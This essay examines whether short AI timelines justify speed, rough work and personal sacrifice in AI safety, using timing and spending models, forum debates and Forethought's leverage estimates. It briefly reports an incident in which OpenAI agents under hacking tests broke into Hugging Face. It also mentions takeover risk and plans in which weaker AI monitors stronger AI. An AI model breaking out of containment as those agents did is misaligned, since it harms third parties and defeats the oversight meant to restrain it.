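# Do Short AI Timelines Justify Speed, Rough Work and Personal Sacrifice?

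## The argument and its five assumptions

AI safety work is research, engineering and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Alignment researchers try to build systems that pursue the goals their makers intended. Control researchers try to get useful work out of systems they cannot yet trust, and evaluators test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Others draft laws, prepare agreements between governments, or build defences that would help however AI systems behave, such as stockpiles of protective equipment against an engineered disease. Much of the field grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out, with numbers where they can, how to do the most good with a career or a donation. They do much of their arguing in public on the EA Forum.

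Many of these people plan around the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI able to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the pace of science or, if its goals clash with human ones, by taking control from humanity. A timeline is a forecast of when that will happen, ideally given as a spread of probabilities over years. For example, someone might put 10% on arrival before 2028, 30% before 2031 and 50% before 2040. In conversation people tend to give only the midpoint, so this person would say "2040", which sounds far off even though they think there is a 30% chance of arrival before 2031.

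A near date feels like an emergency because it gives the work a deadline. Malaria kills people every year, so a late vaccine still saves lives. An AI takeover would be a single event with no second attempt, so the safety work to prevent it would have to be done beforehand. Many people accept this for years without feeling it. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 forum post, describes how its writer came to feel it. The writer, who makes videos for an AI safety organisation, had found the case for extreme risk intellectually convincing in 2022 but had not done much about it. Then in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which the company was testing on hacking tasks, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The writer had counted on five to ten years for politicians and the public to react, and now fears that even a successful public response would come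 too late.

The writer says these views rest heavily on gut feeling. The break-in is good evidence about how badly a leading company contained its agents but weaker evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, and the post moves from one to the other rather quickly. People also associate the word "emergency" with habits like skipping the paperwork and staying up all night. Anna Salamon, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, wrote an essay about which of those habits suit AI risk.

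### Five assumptions

The case for urgency usually turns up in fragments, in forum posts, podcasts and career advice. Put together, it needs five assumptions:

1. Transformative AI may well arrive soon.
2. Work that lands after it arrives is worth little.
3. Effort achieves more in early worlds (futures in which transformative AI arrives before some stated date) than in late ones, because few people are prepared.
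4. Working faster, rougher and longer yields more good work before the deadline.
5. The costs are small beside the stakes, or they fall after the deadline.

If all five assumptions hold, an hour of work this year is worth far more than an hour in 2035, and people who care about the outcome should work as many hours as they can.

Assumptions 1 to 3 concern what an hour of work is worth, while 4 and 5 concern whether haste produces more useful hours and what is lost by it. A researcher can accept that AI is probably three years away, that late work is useless and that hardly anyone is ready, and still go home at six, because none of that shows that a tired person gets more done. I suspect writers often skip this step, arguing at length for an early date and then treating the case for long hours as proved.

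Assumption 2 depends on the payoff lag, the time between starting a piece of work and its having an effect. A project with a lag of five years will have no effect in time if AI arrives in three. Assumption 5 makes it easy to weigh a personal sacrifice against the whole human future, and any sacrifice looks tiny by that comparison. Losing a night's sleep improves the odds of a good future very slightly at best, so the sacrifice has to be weighed against that small improvement.

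### Speed, rough work and sacrifice

People conclude from these assumptions, often all at once, that they should work fast, accept rough work, and make personal sacrifices. One of these conclusions can be right even if another is wrong.

Speed means reaching a result in less calendar time. The case for it requires little more than some chance that advanced AI arrives early and some loss if the result comes late. Someone who gives early arrival only a 10% chance should still prefer a finding in March to the same finding in September. Researchers can save time by dropping a side project, hiring help, asking two reviewers to read at the same time, or choosing a question that can be answered sooner. These steps take money or displace other projects, but they don't make the finding worse.

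Haste is speed gained by cutting checks, reflection or rest. Ajeya Cotra, who later led technical AI safety grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave an example in an interview published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in February 2026. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, hundreds of people lost, or feared losing, grants that its charitable foundation had promised. Cotra had never made a grant before, but she made fifty in about six weeks, without time to investigate any of them in depth. The haste was probably sound, since the applicants needed an answer quickly and a funder can decline to renew a poor grant. Later she spent months on one narrow call for proposals for tests of AI agents, which led to $25 million in grants. She conceded that a critic could say she might have funded twice as much, across ten areas, with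 less effort on each.

Rough work, released before the checks its author would normally want, is justified only if the time saved is worth more than the errors let through, which is a demanding form of assumption 4. Assumption 5 helps less here than it seems to, because a false result misleads colleagues within a month or so, well before any deadline, and they have less time to discover the error if timelines are short.

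Personal sacrifice takes several forms. Losing sleep harms the work itself within days, so the case for it depends mainly on whether tired people produce more. Giving up savings or a degree does its harm years later, and does its full harm only if the world carries on more or less as before. The case for giving those up therefore depends heavily on how likely it is that timelines are short.

Students have already acted on such odds. According to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*, Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, told Forbes she had worried that she might not live to graduate because of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board). She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and has no plans to return to MIT. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who was active in the university's AI safety club, gave Forbes another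 reason for leaving college: if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, each year in college is a year taken from a short career. That reasoning would apply just as well to a student with no interest in safety, because it depends on an early date but not on any claim about preparedness or the value of late work.

### Who argues this way

The phrase "crunch time" recurs in public statements of urgency. It usually means the short period around the first AI that can cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, when people may do much of the decisive safety work. Some writers use it to mean the present.

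In *The Game Board has been Flipped*, posted on the EA Forum in January, Lintz (2025) listed seven recent developments and concluded that they made many plans for governing AI obsolete. They included shorter timelines, the Trump presidency, the Chinese company DeepSeek's progress and huge spending on data centres. Lintz wrote that there was "a good chance we're entering crunch time" and that this should change what people work on. Lintz advised people to be able to explain how their work today would matter within a few years, and to discount heavily any plan that needs longer. Even a 30% chance of advanced AI arriving within four years could be enough to make that case a top priority, Lintz argued, because early scenarios come first and preparing for them often takes little away from preparing for later ones.

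This argument is about which projects to choose, and it doesn't discuss sleep or savings. The post is a small example of rough work, though, because Lintz put off the details to publish quickly and warned that many of the judgements would shift. A reader soon objected that the past year had gone against some of them, since open models had moved closer to the best private ones and researchers inside the leading companies seemed mostly worse placed to do research than those outside. The second point weighed against the post's advice to get a job at one of those companies. Lintz replied that insiders would matter most around the time AGI arrives, and offered to add caveats. The roughness did little harm here, because the post included a warning and a critic responded in public.

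By August 2025 the mood had reached the general press. In the Atlantic article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong (2025) wrote that people in the industry who warned of an apocalypse were growing more panicked and harder to dismiss.

In an 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, Cotra uses "crunch time" for a period, still ahead, that begins when AI has automated all or nearly all AI research. By default, it might last about twelve months before the arrival of a superintelligence that nobody can control. During that period, and perhaps somewhat earlier, she says people should turn to "very short-term things rather than things that have long lead times". Until then, she wants people to start the slow work that the AI systems of that period will be bad at speeding up, such as building factories and stockpiles against pandemics or holding the years of public discussion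 that would have to come before a treaty between the United States and China.

Cotra and Lintz therefore give nearly opposite advice about a five-year project, mainly because they disagree about assumption 2. Lintz discounts such a project because it may finish too late. Cotra values some of these projects because nobody will be able to start them later. She also expects some of the most useful work to come after powerful AI arrives, when researchers and foundations could pay for large amounts of AI labour to make the next systems safe. She grants that this plan would fail if AI went from useful to overwhelming within days or weeks. She would also much rather society spread the transition over ten or twenty years than rushed through it in one.

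In April 2026 Nathan Labenz reposted the interview on his own podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. In *It's Crunch Time* he wrote that "crunch time is arguably here now" and urged listeners to get off the sidelines. He had reasons to think so. Cotra had announced in March that she had underestimated AI again, with predictions from January already starting to come true, and Anthropic had since revealed a much stronger model. But Cotra had spoken of crunch time as still to come. A listener who accepted Labenz's date and followed her advice for crunch time would abandon the slow projects that she wanted people to begin beforehand.

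The most personal version of the argument is an older one. In *Imagine AGI killed us all in three years*, Kyriacos (2023) asked forum readers to suppose that "GPT-8" arrives in 2026, improves very fast and kills everyone, and then to name the biggest mistakes that they and their community had made. Kyriacos, who spent about a tenth of his working time on AI safety, answered first: "In this world I probably should have committed my life to it." Greg Colbourn regretted not going all out for a global moratorium, and said his other work was starting to feel like rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. Another reader regretted not moving fast enough into interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Derek Shiller argued that if AI is dangerous enough to kill everyone in three years, no feasible amount of extra interpretability research would save anybody. He thought effort should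 go into limiting the damage that early systems can do, for example by preparing ways to shut down the big cloud services quickly.

Shiller's reply is a problem for assumption 3, since a deadline can be so close that a whole line of work achieves nothing. The exercise has a larger fault. It supposes that the catastrophe has happened, which sets the odds of an early catastrophe at 100%, so everyone who takes part can only regret having done too little. There is no companion thread for people who left a degree or spent their savings in 2023 and are still alive in October 2026. Their survival does not show that they judged the odds badly, because a 10% risk usually passes without incident. But they did have losses, and the thread leaves those out.

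### Doubts about the early date

Some early critics rejected assumption 1. The economist Robin Hanson, in a forum exchange from before ChatGPT, wrote that AGI was not remotely close and that he did not believe people who claimed to see signs of it. He argued that machines had taken over jobs at a fairly steady rate for at least a century. If that trend continued, full AGI was a long way off, and an early arrival would take a huge and unprecedented lump of innovation. He was also wary of researchers who say that their own field needs more money. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had put the chance that human labour would be obsolete at about 15% within ten years and 35% within twenty. Hanson called those "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them, though he thought a few people should keep watch.

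Since then even the long forecasts have shortened. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel in New York where the moderator asked who thought AGI was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight people raised their hands. Cotra didn't, because her timelines were somewhat longer. She expected AI that beats the best human experts at any task done remotely on a computer, probably in the early 2030s. But forecasts have moved in both directions. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a sceptical forum post, points out that the forecasting site Metaculus went from 2030 to 2033 within a year, while in 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raised its estimate of the pace of progress.

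## Why an hour of work now can be worth more than an hour later

Nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, so anyone planning a year's work has to compare an hour now with an hour later without knowing how much time is left. Two Oxford researchers made this comparison about a decade ago, when experts typically expected human-level AI in 2040 or later. Toby Ord concluded that most specific research on a risk could wait. Owen Cotton-Barratt started from some of the same considerations and found reasons to do more of it right away.

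### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Global Priorities Project, 2014), the philosopher Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell how likely it is, what form it will take and what would help against it. He imagines someone who thinks AI is the largest existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or some equally permanent loss, and who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. It may then turn out that another risk or another part of the AI problem mattered more, that policy would have done more good than research, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by working later, when she knew more.

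Other considerations favour working early. Course setting means finding out that a movement is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it, which achieves more the earlier it happens. Ord's example is a community that trains specialists in one risk when it should be training people who can move between risks. Self-improvement is anything that lastingly increases what a person or organisation can do, such as a degree, better time management or political influence. Growth means investing labour or money now to have more later. Ord thought an hour spent early on recruiting people to the cause could well produce a hundred extra hours of work, but he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

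The last consideration, serial depth, applies to work whose stages must be done in order, like building the floors of a skyscraper. If research needs a long sequence of steps, adding many people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this consideration, because the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

To apply this to AI, he took a date from a survey of 174 experts, whose median year for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040; a subgroup of leading researchers gave 2050. So he assumed that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years ahead. Over that span, he guessed, specific research done immediately could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while an hour spent on growth or on setting a better course could produce ten times as much value. He wanted the next decade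 to go mostly to building the field and choosing its direction, and the decades after that to specialist work.

Both figures are guesses, and both assume a long wait. At an illustrative 5% a year, money multiplies by 4.3 over thirty years but by only 1.16 over three. A movement that grows by 20% a year gets 1.7 times as large in three years, and many of its recruits will still be learning the subject. Nearsightedness also matters less over a short wait, because researchers can study systems that resemble the ones they are worried about. By Ord's reasoning, someone who was sure the wait would be three years should go straight to specialist work. But in the more recent *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down a date and asks how to plan wisely when it is deeply uncertain.

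Readers of Ord's 2014 essay thought he had undersold early research. One argued that doing interesting research is a better way to attract researchers than talking about it, which draws people who like talking, and that concrete work teaches things that planning does not. The same reader pointed out that a movement may disband, or a person lose interest, before the later work gets done. Ord had already granted part of this. He thought some specialist work was worth doing early to find out whether a risk was credible, to win academic respect or to keep donors interested, but he valued it for those effects rather than for its findings.

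A second reader asked whether 25 to 35 years was really that long. If AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research will happen after the twentieth year, then one person's share of the research is much larger in the ten-year case. An anonymous reply said that the gain cancels out, because whoever comes early takes the easy problems and leaves harder ones to the rest. That is correct if AI arrives in 50 years, when it hardly matters who did which part, but not if it arrives in 10, because the people who would have done the rest never get to do it. The whole case for preferring an hour now therefore rests on the possibility that AI arrives that soon.

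*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes the same trade-off over much shorter periods. It models when an AI developer with a twelve-month lead should pause and move its computing power to safety research. An early safety finding protects more of the development that follows, but it loses more of its value before any given later model appears. Stronger models can also make safety research more productive. Pausing immediately is therefore not necessarily best, even when everything happens within a few years.

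### Cotton-Barratt's model

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, combines three claims: people don't know when they will have to face AI risk, extra work on a problem has diminishing returns, and more people will work on the problem in the future than do now. One more contribution therefore adds a lot if AI comes soon, when only the people already around will have had a chance to help, and little if it comes late, when a large field will have had decades to prepare.

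How much more depends on how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt used a rule derived in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. It concerns problems that someone has to solve only once, like proving a theorem, where effort achieves nothing until it passes some threshold and nobody knows the threshold even to within a factor of ten. In that state of ignorance it is reasonable to treat each doubling of the effort as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If the threshold lies somewhere between x and y, the chance of success by the time people have spent z is

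log(z/x) / log(y/x)

and the chance that one further unit makes the difference is 1/(z × w), where w is the natural logarithm of y/x.

If success requires an unknown amount of work between 1 and 1,000 units (an invented range), and the threshold is equally likely to fall within any doubling, then each doubling of total work adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, whether from 10 to 20 units or from 100 to 200. One more unit adds about 1.4 points when the world has done 10 units and about 0.14 when it has done 100. So the marginal value of work is inversely proportional to the total already done.

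Cotton-Barratt then split the future in two. S is the safety problem if people first face roughly human-level AI within 20 years, and L is the problem if they first face it 20 to 70 years out. He wrote v for the value of a little extra work, p for the probability of facing the problem, n for how relevant work done now will turn out to be (which is where Ord's nearsightedness comes in), and r for all the relevant work that the problem will receive before the deadline. The comparison is

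v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The last ratio is inverted relative to the others because the more total work there is, the less each extra piece is worth. He asked a few researchers at the institute for the numbers.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Odds of early against late arrival | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of present work | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
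| r(L)/r(S) | Total work before the deadline | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work done up to 2015 | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The product of the first three medians is 3.3, so extra work on early-arrival scenarios came out about three times as valuable as extra work on late-arrival ones, even though the typical respondent thought early arrival much less likely.

This calculation ignores any effect that work today has on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt therefore built a rival model that goes to the other extreme, in which the work on each problem grows exponentially from whatever people have already done. Someone who raises the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher for good, so what counts is how large a percentage one hour adds to h, the work done so far:

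v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The medians give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival. This model assumes that growth never levels off, which favours work on late arrival, and Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models.

The inputs are weakly supported, since they came from a handful of colleagues and only the odds of early arrival were based on a discussion. The direct-value calculation uses the median estimate for each input, including a tenfold ratio of total work. Changing that ratio alone to the lowest estimate, 1.4, lowers the answer to about 0.5, and changing it to the highest, 30, raises the answer to about 10. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that using a different person's estimates might change the conclusion. He claimed only that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude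 more valuable than the other, and that the lack of attention to early arrival might be a mistake.

Cotton-Barratt thought the field should prepare separately for advanced AI arriving early and arriving late, because a single strategy for both might serve neither well. He advised that work for a late date aim mainly at attracting attention and further work, while work for an early date should tackle the problem directly, if necessary by guessing what the first systems will look like, so that there is a solution in at least some cases. When a reader of *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, the forum post announcing the report, asked what early-date work would involve, he suggested studying the likeliest designs for advanced AI, designing ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values. He added that all of these might prove useless and still have been worth trying.

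Cotton-Barratt also expected too few people to work on early arrival, because someone who gives it a 1% chance and works on it for twenty years will, in 99 cases out of 100, look as if they wasted their time. But he worried that a field that grew too large and too loud about early dates could look silly when those dates passed, and then struggle to get a hearing for the more likely late case.

### Comparing the two hours

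Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at an early date with work aimed at a late one. Someone deciding how much to do this year faces a slightly different comparison, between an hour now and an hour after the early date has passed. His rule of 1 divided by the total answers that too. Let p be the probability of an early world, let a be the total work that people do before arrival in early worlds, and let b be the total in late ones. An hour now counts in both kinds of world, so its expected value is

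p/a + (1 − p)/b

An hour later counts only if there is a later, so its expected value is

(1 − p)/b

Dividing the value of the hour now by the value of the later hour, and writing k for b/a, gives

1 + k × p/(1 − p)

The 1 is the value of an hour now if AI comes late, in which case the hour does as much good as a later one. The rest is the extra value it has because it also counts if AI comes early. The factor k is the leverage of early effort, and p/(1 − p) is the odds of early arrival, so a 10% chance means odds of one to nine.

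Suppose people do 10 units of work in early worlds and 100 in late ones, so k is 10. These numbers are illustrative, though the ratio happens to match Cotton-Barratt's median.

| Chance of early arrival | Value of an hour now | Value of an hour later | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0109 | 0.0099 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.019 | 0.009 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 0.055 | 0.005 | 11 |

At 1%, an hour now and an hour later are worth nearly the same. At 10%, which most people would describe as "probably not soon", an hour now is already worth twice as much as an hour later. At 50% it is worth eleven times as much, partly because the later hour loses value. Going from 1% to 50% makes an hour now about five times as valuable and an hour later about half as valuable. Someone who moves from 1% to 50% should therefore consider each hour of this year's work about five times as important as before, not eleven.

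The 1 in the formula applies only to work that would still be useful if AI came late. Work tailored to the systems of the next two or three years may be useless by 2045, in which case the ratio is k × p/(1 − p). In the same example, that ratio is 0.1 when p is 1%, 1.1 when p is 10% and 10 when p is 50%. So at 1%, an hour spent on such work is worth about a tenth of an hour saved for later.

### What the formula leaves out

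The derivation treats an hour now as fully useful whenever AI arrives. Ord's nearsightedness and the payoff lag both deny that. Let s be the share of a later hour's value that an hour now keeps if AI comes late, and f the share of its value that arrives in time if AI comes early. The ratio becomes

s + f × k × p/(1 − p)

If s is a tenth, as Ord guesses, k is still 10 and everything is finished in time, an hour now is worth 0.2 later hours at a 1% chance of early arrival, 1.2 at 10% and 10 at 50%. If the project has only a 50% chance of finishing before an early arrival, the figure at 10% drops to about 0.7, and it would be better to wait. Ord's correction hardly matters when the chance of early arrival is above 50%, because nearly all the value of the hour then comes from worlds where AI arrives early. For someone who puts that chance at 5% or 10%, the correction can determine whether it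 is better to work now or wait.

The formula also leaves out growth. Suppose an hour of recruiting now yields three hours of work, all of them too late for an early arrival. That hour is worth three later hours, while an hour of direct work now is worth 2.1 if the chance of early arrival is 10% and 11 if it is 50%. The two are equally valuable at a chance of about 17%. If recruiting yields the hundred hours that Ord thought possible, it is worth more than direct work until the chance of early arrival passes 90%. The formula is therefore a poor guide for anyone choosing between research and building up the field, unless they have some idea of how many hours their recruits will contribute and when.

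The rule of 1 divided by the total can also fail, because it holds only across the range where the problem might plausibly be solved, and some problems need a minimum amount of work. If even the easiest solution takes 50 units of work, people in a world that manages 10 will fail, and an eleventh unit won't change that. Derek Shiller raised this objection to more interpretability research in a world with three years left, and it would make k zero for that kind of work. The Global Priorities Project essay gives the example of a task that contains a known stretch of repetitive labour, where nobody can succeed before finishing it. Some problems may also have no solution.

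Nobody knows how much work the world will do before an early arrival, and this uncertainty raises the value of early work a little. That value depends on the average of 1 divided by the total work, which is larger than 1 divided by the average total. If early worlds get either 5 units or 15, with equal chances, the average is still 10, but k is 13 instead of 10.

A high ratio doesn't show that either hour achieves much. The width of the range of possible difficulties, w, is the same in both worlds, so it cancels out of the ratio. But a wide range lowers the chance that any one contribution is decisive. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a forum post that works through the same mathematics, suggests "moderate fatalism", the attitude that you are unlikely to make the difference but the small chance can still justify the effort. The post also lists what the simple model leaves out,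 including the value of a partial solution and the fact that nobody's beliefs about difficulty are spread evenly across the range.

Lastly, the formula compares equal hours, so even a ratio of 11 is no argument for working nights if tired hours produce little.

### When funders should spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to turn such considerations into a schedule, in this case for spending money. It models a single funder who controls all the effective altruism money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research and how much on influence, meaning any control over how companies and governments develop AI. The rest stays invested and grows.

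Research and influence are stocks that spending adds to, with sharply diminishing returns. With the values that Cook chose, doubling a year's research spending adds only 1.23 times as much research. Influence fades quickly, with a half-life of about three years, and becomes more expensive as more people compete for it. The two stocks combine into a level of preparedness, and the chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, which is flat when preparedness is very low, steep in the middle and flat again near certainty. The funder wants to maximise

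U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, Q(t) is the chance of success with the preparedness the funder has by then, and d is a discount of 2% a year, mainly for other catastrophes that could make the work pointless.

Cook and Corlouer used a computer to search for the best spending schedule, then compared it with spending 2% of the money on research and 2% on influence every year, which was somewhat above their estimate of what the community was then spending. They varied the median date of AGI and the difficulty of the problem. An easy problem had a 25% chance of success if AGI arrived that year, a medium one 10%, and a hard one 4%.

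| Median date of AGI | Gain, easy problem | Gain, medium problem | Gain, hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 37.6% | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| 2040 | 18.4% | 14.9% | 5.9% |
| 2050 | 11.8% | 12.0% | 1.6% |

These are relative gains, so an increase of 38% would raise a 20% chance of success to about 28%. The best spending rate is higher for earlier dates. For an easy problem, it was about 25% of the money a year over the 2020s with a median date of 2030, and about 15% with a median date of 2050.

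If the problem is hard and the median is 2050, timing hardly matters, because the funder starts on the flat left end of the S-curve and no spending schedule gets far up the slope. Spending can be urgent without achieving much, since the hard 2030 case has the highest spending rate, about 35% a year, but a fairly modest gain of 12%.

An S-shaped curve can also reverse the usual advice, because the first units of work may be worth less than the ones in the middle. Under the rule of 1 divided by the total, the first units are always the most valuable. Cook and Corlouer found rare cases where a funder who expects AGI by about 2030 should still save for a later arrival, because success is very unlikely now and a few decades of preparation would reach the steep part of the curve. In other cases, it was better to bet on early arrival even though the median forecast was 2050, when influence fades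 fast and research can't replace it.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an earlier forum post, used a simpler model and found much lower spending rates, peaking at about 3% a year for a median AGI date around 2050 and 5% for a median only ten years away. Much of the difference probably comes from how the models value leftover money. In the simpler model, money that survives until a friendly AGI arrives can still do good, so the funder has a reason to hold some back. Its author reported that an earlier version, which gave leftover money no value, spent far more each decade. Cook and Corlouer also give it no value. A funder's view of what money can buy after AGI may therefore matter as much as the expected date of AGI.

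Cook and Corlouer thought the largest weakness of their model was its treatment of research done by others, such as universities. If outsiders do a great deal, the funder's schedule makes little difference. They also acknowledged assuming that spending could not delay AGI and that the returns to spending stay the same from year to year. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". Their text gives a gain of around 30% for the medium case with a 2040 median, which is twice the figure in their table.

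The starting sum was a worse problem. They counted about $32 billion of wealth within effective altruism, but $17 billion of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed weeks after they published. By their calculations, halving the starting money cuts the measure of success by about 31%, which is more than the best schedule adds in most of the cases in the table.

Commenters on the forum questioned the model as well as its inputs. Phil Trammell, an economist who had built his own models of when to give, thought the approach was broadly right for someone who controls the whole budget. But a funder who controls only part of it has to consider how the others will respond, which makes the problem a game that is much harder to solve. He also found errors that he thought were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One concerned the "fire alarm", a final period in which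 everyone knows that AGI is close and the funder can spend what remains. The value of waiting for it seemed to depend on whether the modeller counted in dollars or in millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results assumed no such period. He later said that he had not recomputed the other results with a corrected method, and that the main results would probably overstate the best spending rate if there were many good ways to spend after an alarm.

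Another reader suspected a simpler fault in the model, which assumes that extra spending goes to less and less good projects but never to bad ones. If funders had already paid for every project that looked worthwhile, spending at a higher rate would mean paying for bad ones, and the movement could get a reputation for waste. In a later version, Cook drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges instead of fixing them. The best constant spending rate was then 4% to 6% a year, still above the community's rate but close to the 4% schedule used as the baseline.

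None of this transfers directly to working hours. Cook has said that the model does not cover labour. The earlier *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* drew a comment that the field was short of people more than money, and its author explained the difference in reply. A funder who saves a dollar has more than a dollar later, but workers can't save an hour, except by earning money with it and hiring someone else, which fails if the right people aren't available. They can only choose how to use the hour, and the closest they can come to saving it is to use it for training or recruiting.

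The author tried that version too. With a median arrival date of 2050, 1% of the labour the problem needs and a 20% yearly return on building up the field, the best plan was to only build up the field until 2050, then spend about 30% of each decade's labour on research. That plan leaves a 50% chance that AI arrives before any research is done. The author was not confident of having modelled labour correctly.

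## Whether effort counts for more if AI arrives soon

The case for urgency depends on k, the leverage of early effort. If k is only 1, someone who gives early arrival a 10% chance should value an hour now at about 1.1 later hours, and most of the urgency disappears. Cotton-Barratt's median of 10 for k accounts only for how much work people will do before each date. Some other differences between early and late worlds make k smaller.

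### Why k might be large

One reason for a large k is that few people are at work before an early date. The blog Multiplier, drawing on the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, adds that work for an early date is easier to target. People who expect AI in 2028 can guess fairly well which companies will build it, with what techniques and under which politicians, while people preparing for 2040 have to speculate about all three.

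The risk of a takeover may also be higher if AI comes soon. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, which studies how to prepare for very powerful AI, explains why. The most promising plans for preventing a takeover use weaker AI systems, which people already trust, to train, monitor and restrain stronger ones. These plans work badly if each system is far more capable than the last, and Forethought expects faster progress in worlds where AI comes early. Suppose the risk is 30% in an early world and 15% in a late one (both numbers are invented), and one person's work can remove a fiftieth of it. That work lowers the risk by 0.6 percentage points in the early world and 0.3 in the late one, so k is 2 even if the same number of people work on the problem in both.

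Forethought mentions one reason to doubt that AI is riskier if it arrives early. Today's systems learn from huge amounts of human writing, which may make it relatively easy to train them to act on human values, whereas a system built in 2045 might learn quite differently.

Safety researchers also currently have unusually close ties to the leading AI companies. Many work there or collaborate with people who do, so their ideas have a fair chance of reaching the most important AI systems. Forethought expects this influence to fade as the field gets more crowded, and to fall further if a government takes over the leading project or China takes the lead.

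Few people have put numbers on this. Multiplier estimates that effort has three times as much leverage if the important decisions fall before 2029 as if they fall between 2029 and 2036, and nine times as much as if they fall later. So k is 3 or 9, depending on which late world one compares with. The 9 is close to Cotton-Barratt's 10, but the agreement is weak evidence, because Multiplier got its figures by "crudely repurposing" answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 staff survey at Coefficient Giving, and says they may be totally wrong.

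Even a modest k can change a decision, as the same post shows with a master's degree in public policy. A student would enrol in January 2027, finish in December 2028 and then be 40% more effective until the end of 2036. Greenblatt's rough guess is that 15% of what matters about AI will be decided before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. If leverage is the same throughout, the student gives up 15 points and gains 40% of the next 45, which is 18, so the degree is slightly better than not studying. Weighting the shares by leverage and rescaling them to 100 gives 44, 24, 19 and 13, so the student gives up 44 points to gain 17. The forecast is the same in both calculations, and any k above 1.2 makes the degree the worse choice.

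### What the saved future is worth

Forethought objects that these comparisons leave out how good the future would be if a takeover were prevented. That determines how much preventing one is worth, and it may depend on when AI arrives. The note compares three scenarios, in each of which AI can do all the research needed to improve AI by the end of a given year.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies develops advanced AI first, in a world much like the present one. Few governments or industries outside software have adopted AI on a large scale, and there is no binding international agreement on AI. Capabilities then rise fast because software can improve without new factories. In the 2035 scenario, the leader is probably still American, but perhaps not one of today's leading companies, and China may be ahead if it has learned to make its own advanced chips. People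 will have had a decade to get used to AI at today's level. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and the last stage of AI progress is probably slower, so people may have longer to put human-level AI to work on the remaining problems.

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version, spells out the formula. Let A be the chance of avoiding a takeover, and let V be the value of the future if people do avoid one, on a scale where 0 is the future after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable. If someone's work moves A₀ to A₁ and V₀ to V₁, the gain is

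(A₁ − A₀) × V₀ + A₁ × (V₁ − V₀)

The left-hand term is the value of reducing takeover risk, and the right-hand term is the value of improving the future in other ways. Both depend on something the worker may not control.

Two of the researchers, Mia and Will, then guessed V for each scenario. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in getting close to the best possible future, and that this requires four things to go right.

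| What has to go right | 2027 (Mia / Will) | 2035 (Mia / Will) | 2045 (Mia / Will) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Some of those in power have good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
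| People reflect well and bargain well with those who disagree | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Mia's first row shows why the middle date does best. If AI arrives by the end of 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody can challenge it, and a 22% risk of a coup if it gets one. She gives China a 10% chance of the same advantage, with a 50% risk that a tiny group then controls everything. Together these make a 24% risk, which leaves the 76%. For 2035, the American coup risk drops to 10% because people have had longer to prepare, but China's chance of winning rises to 30%. By 2045, China's chance is 50%, which cancels the benefit of the extra time.

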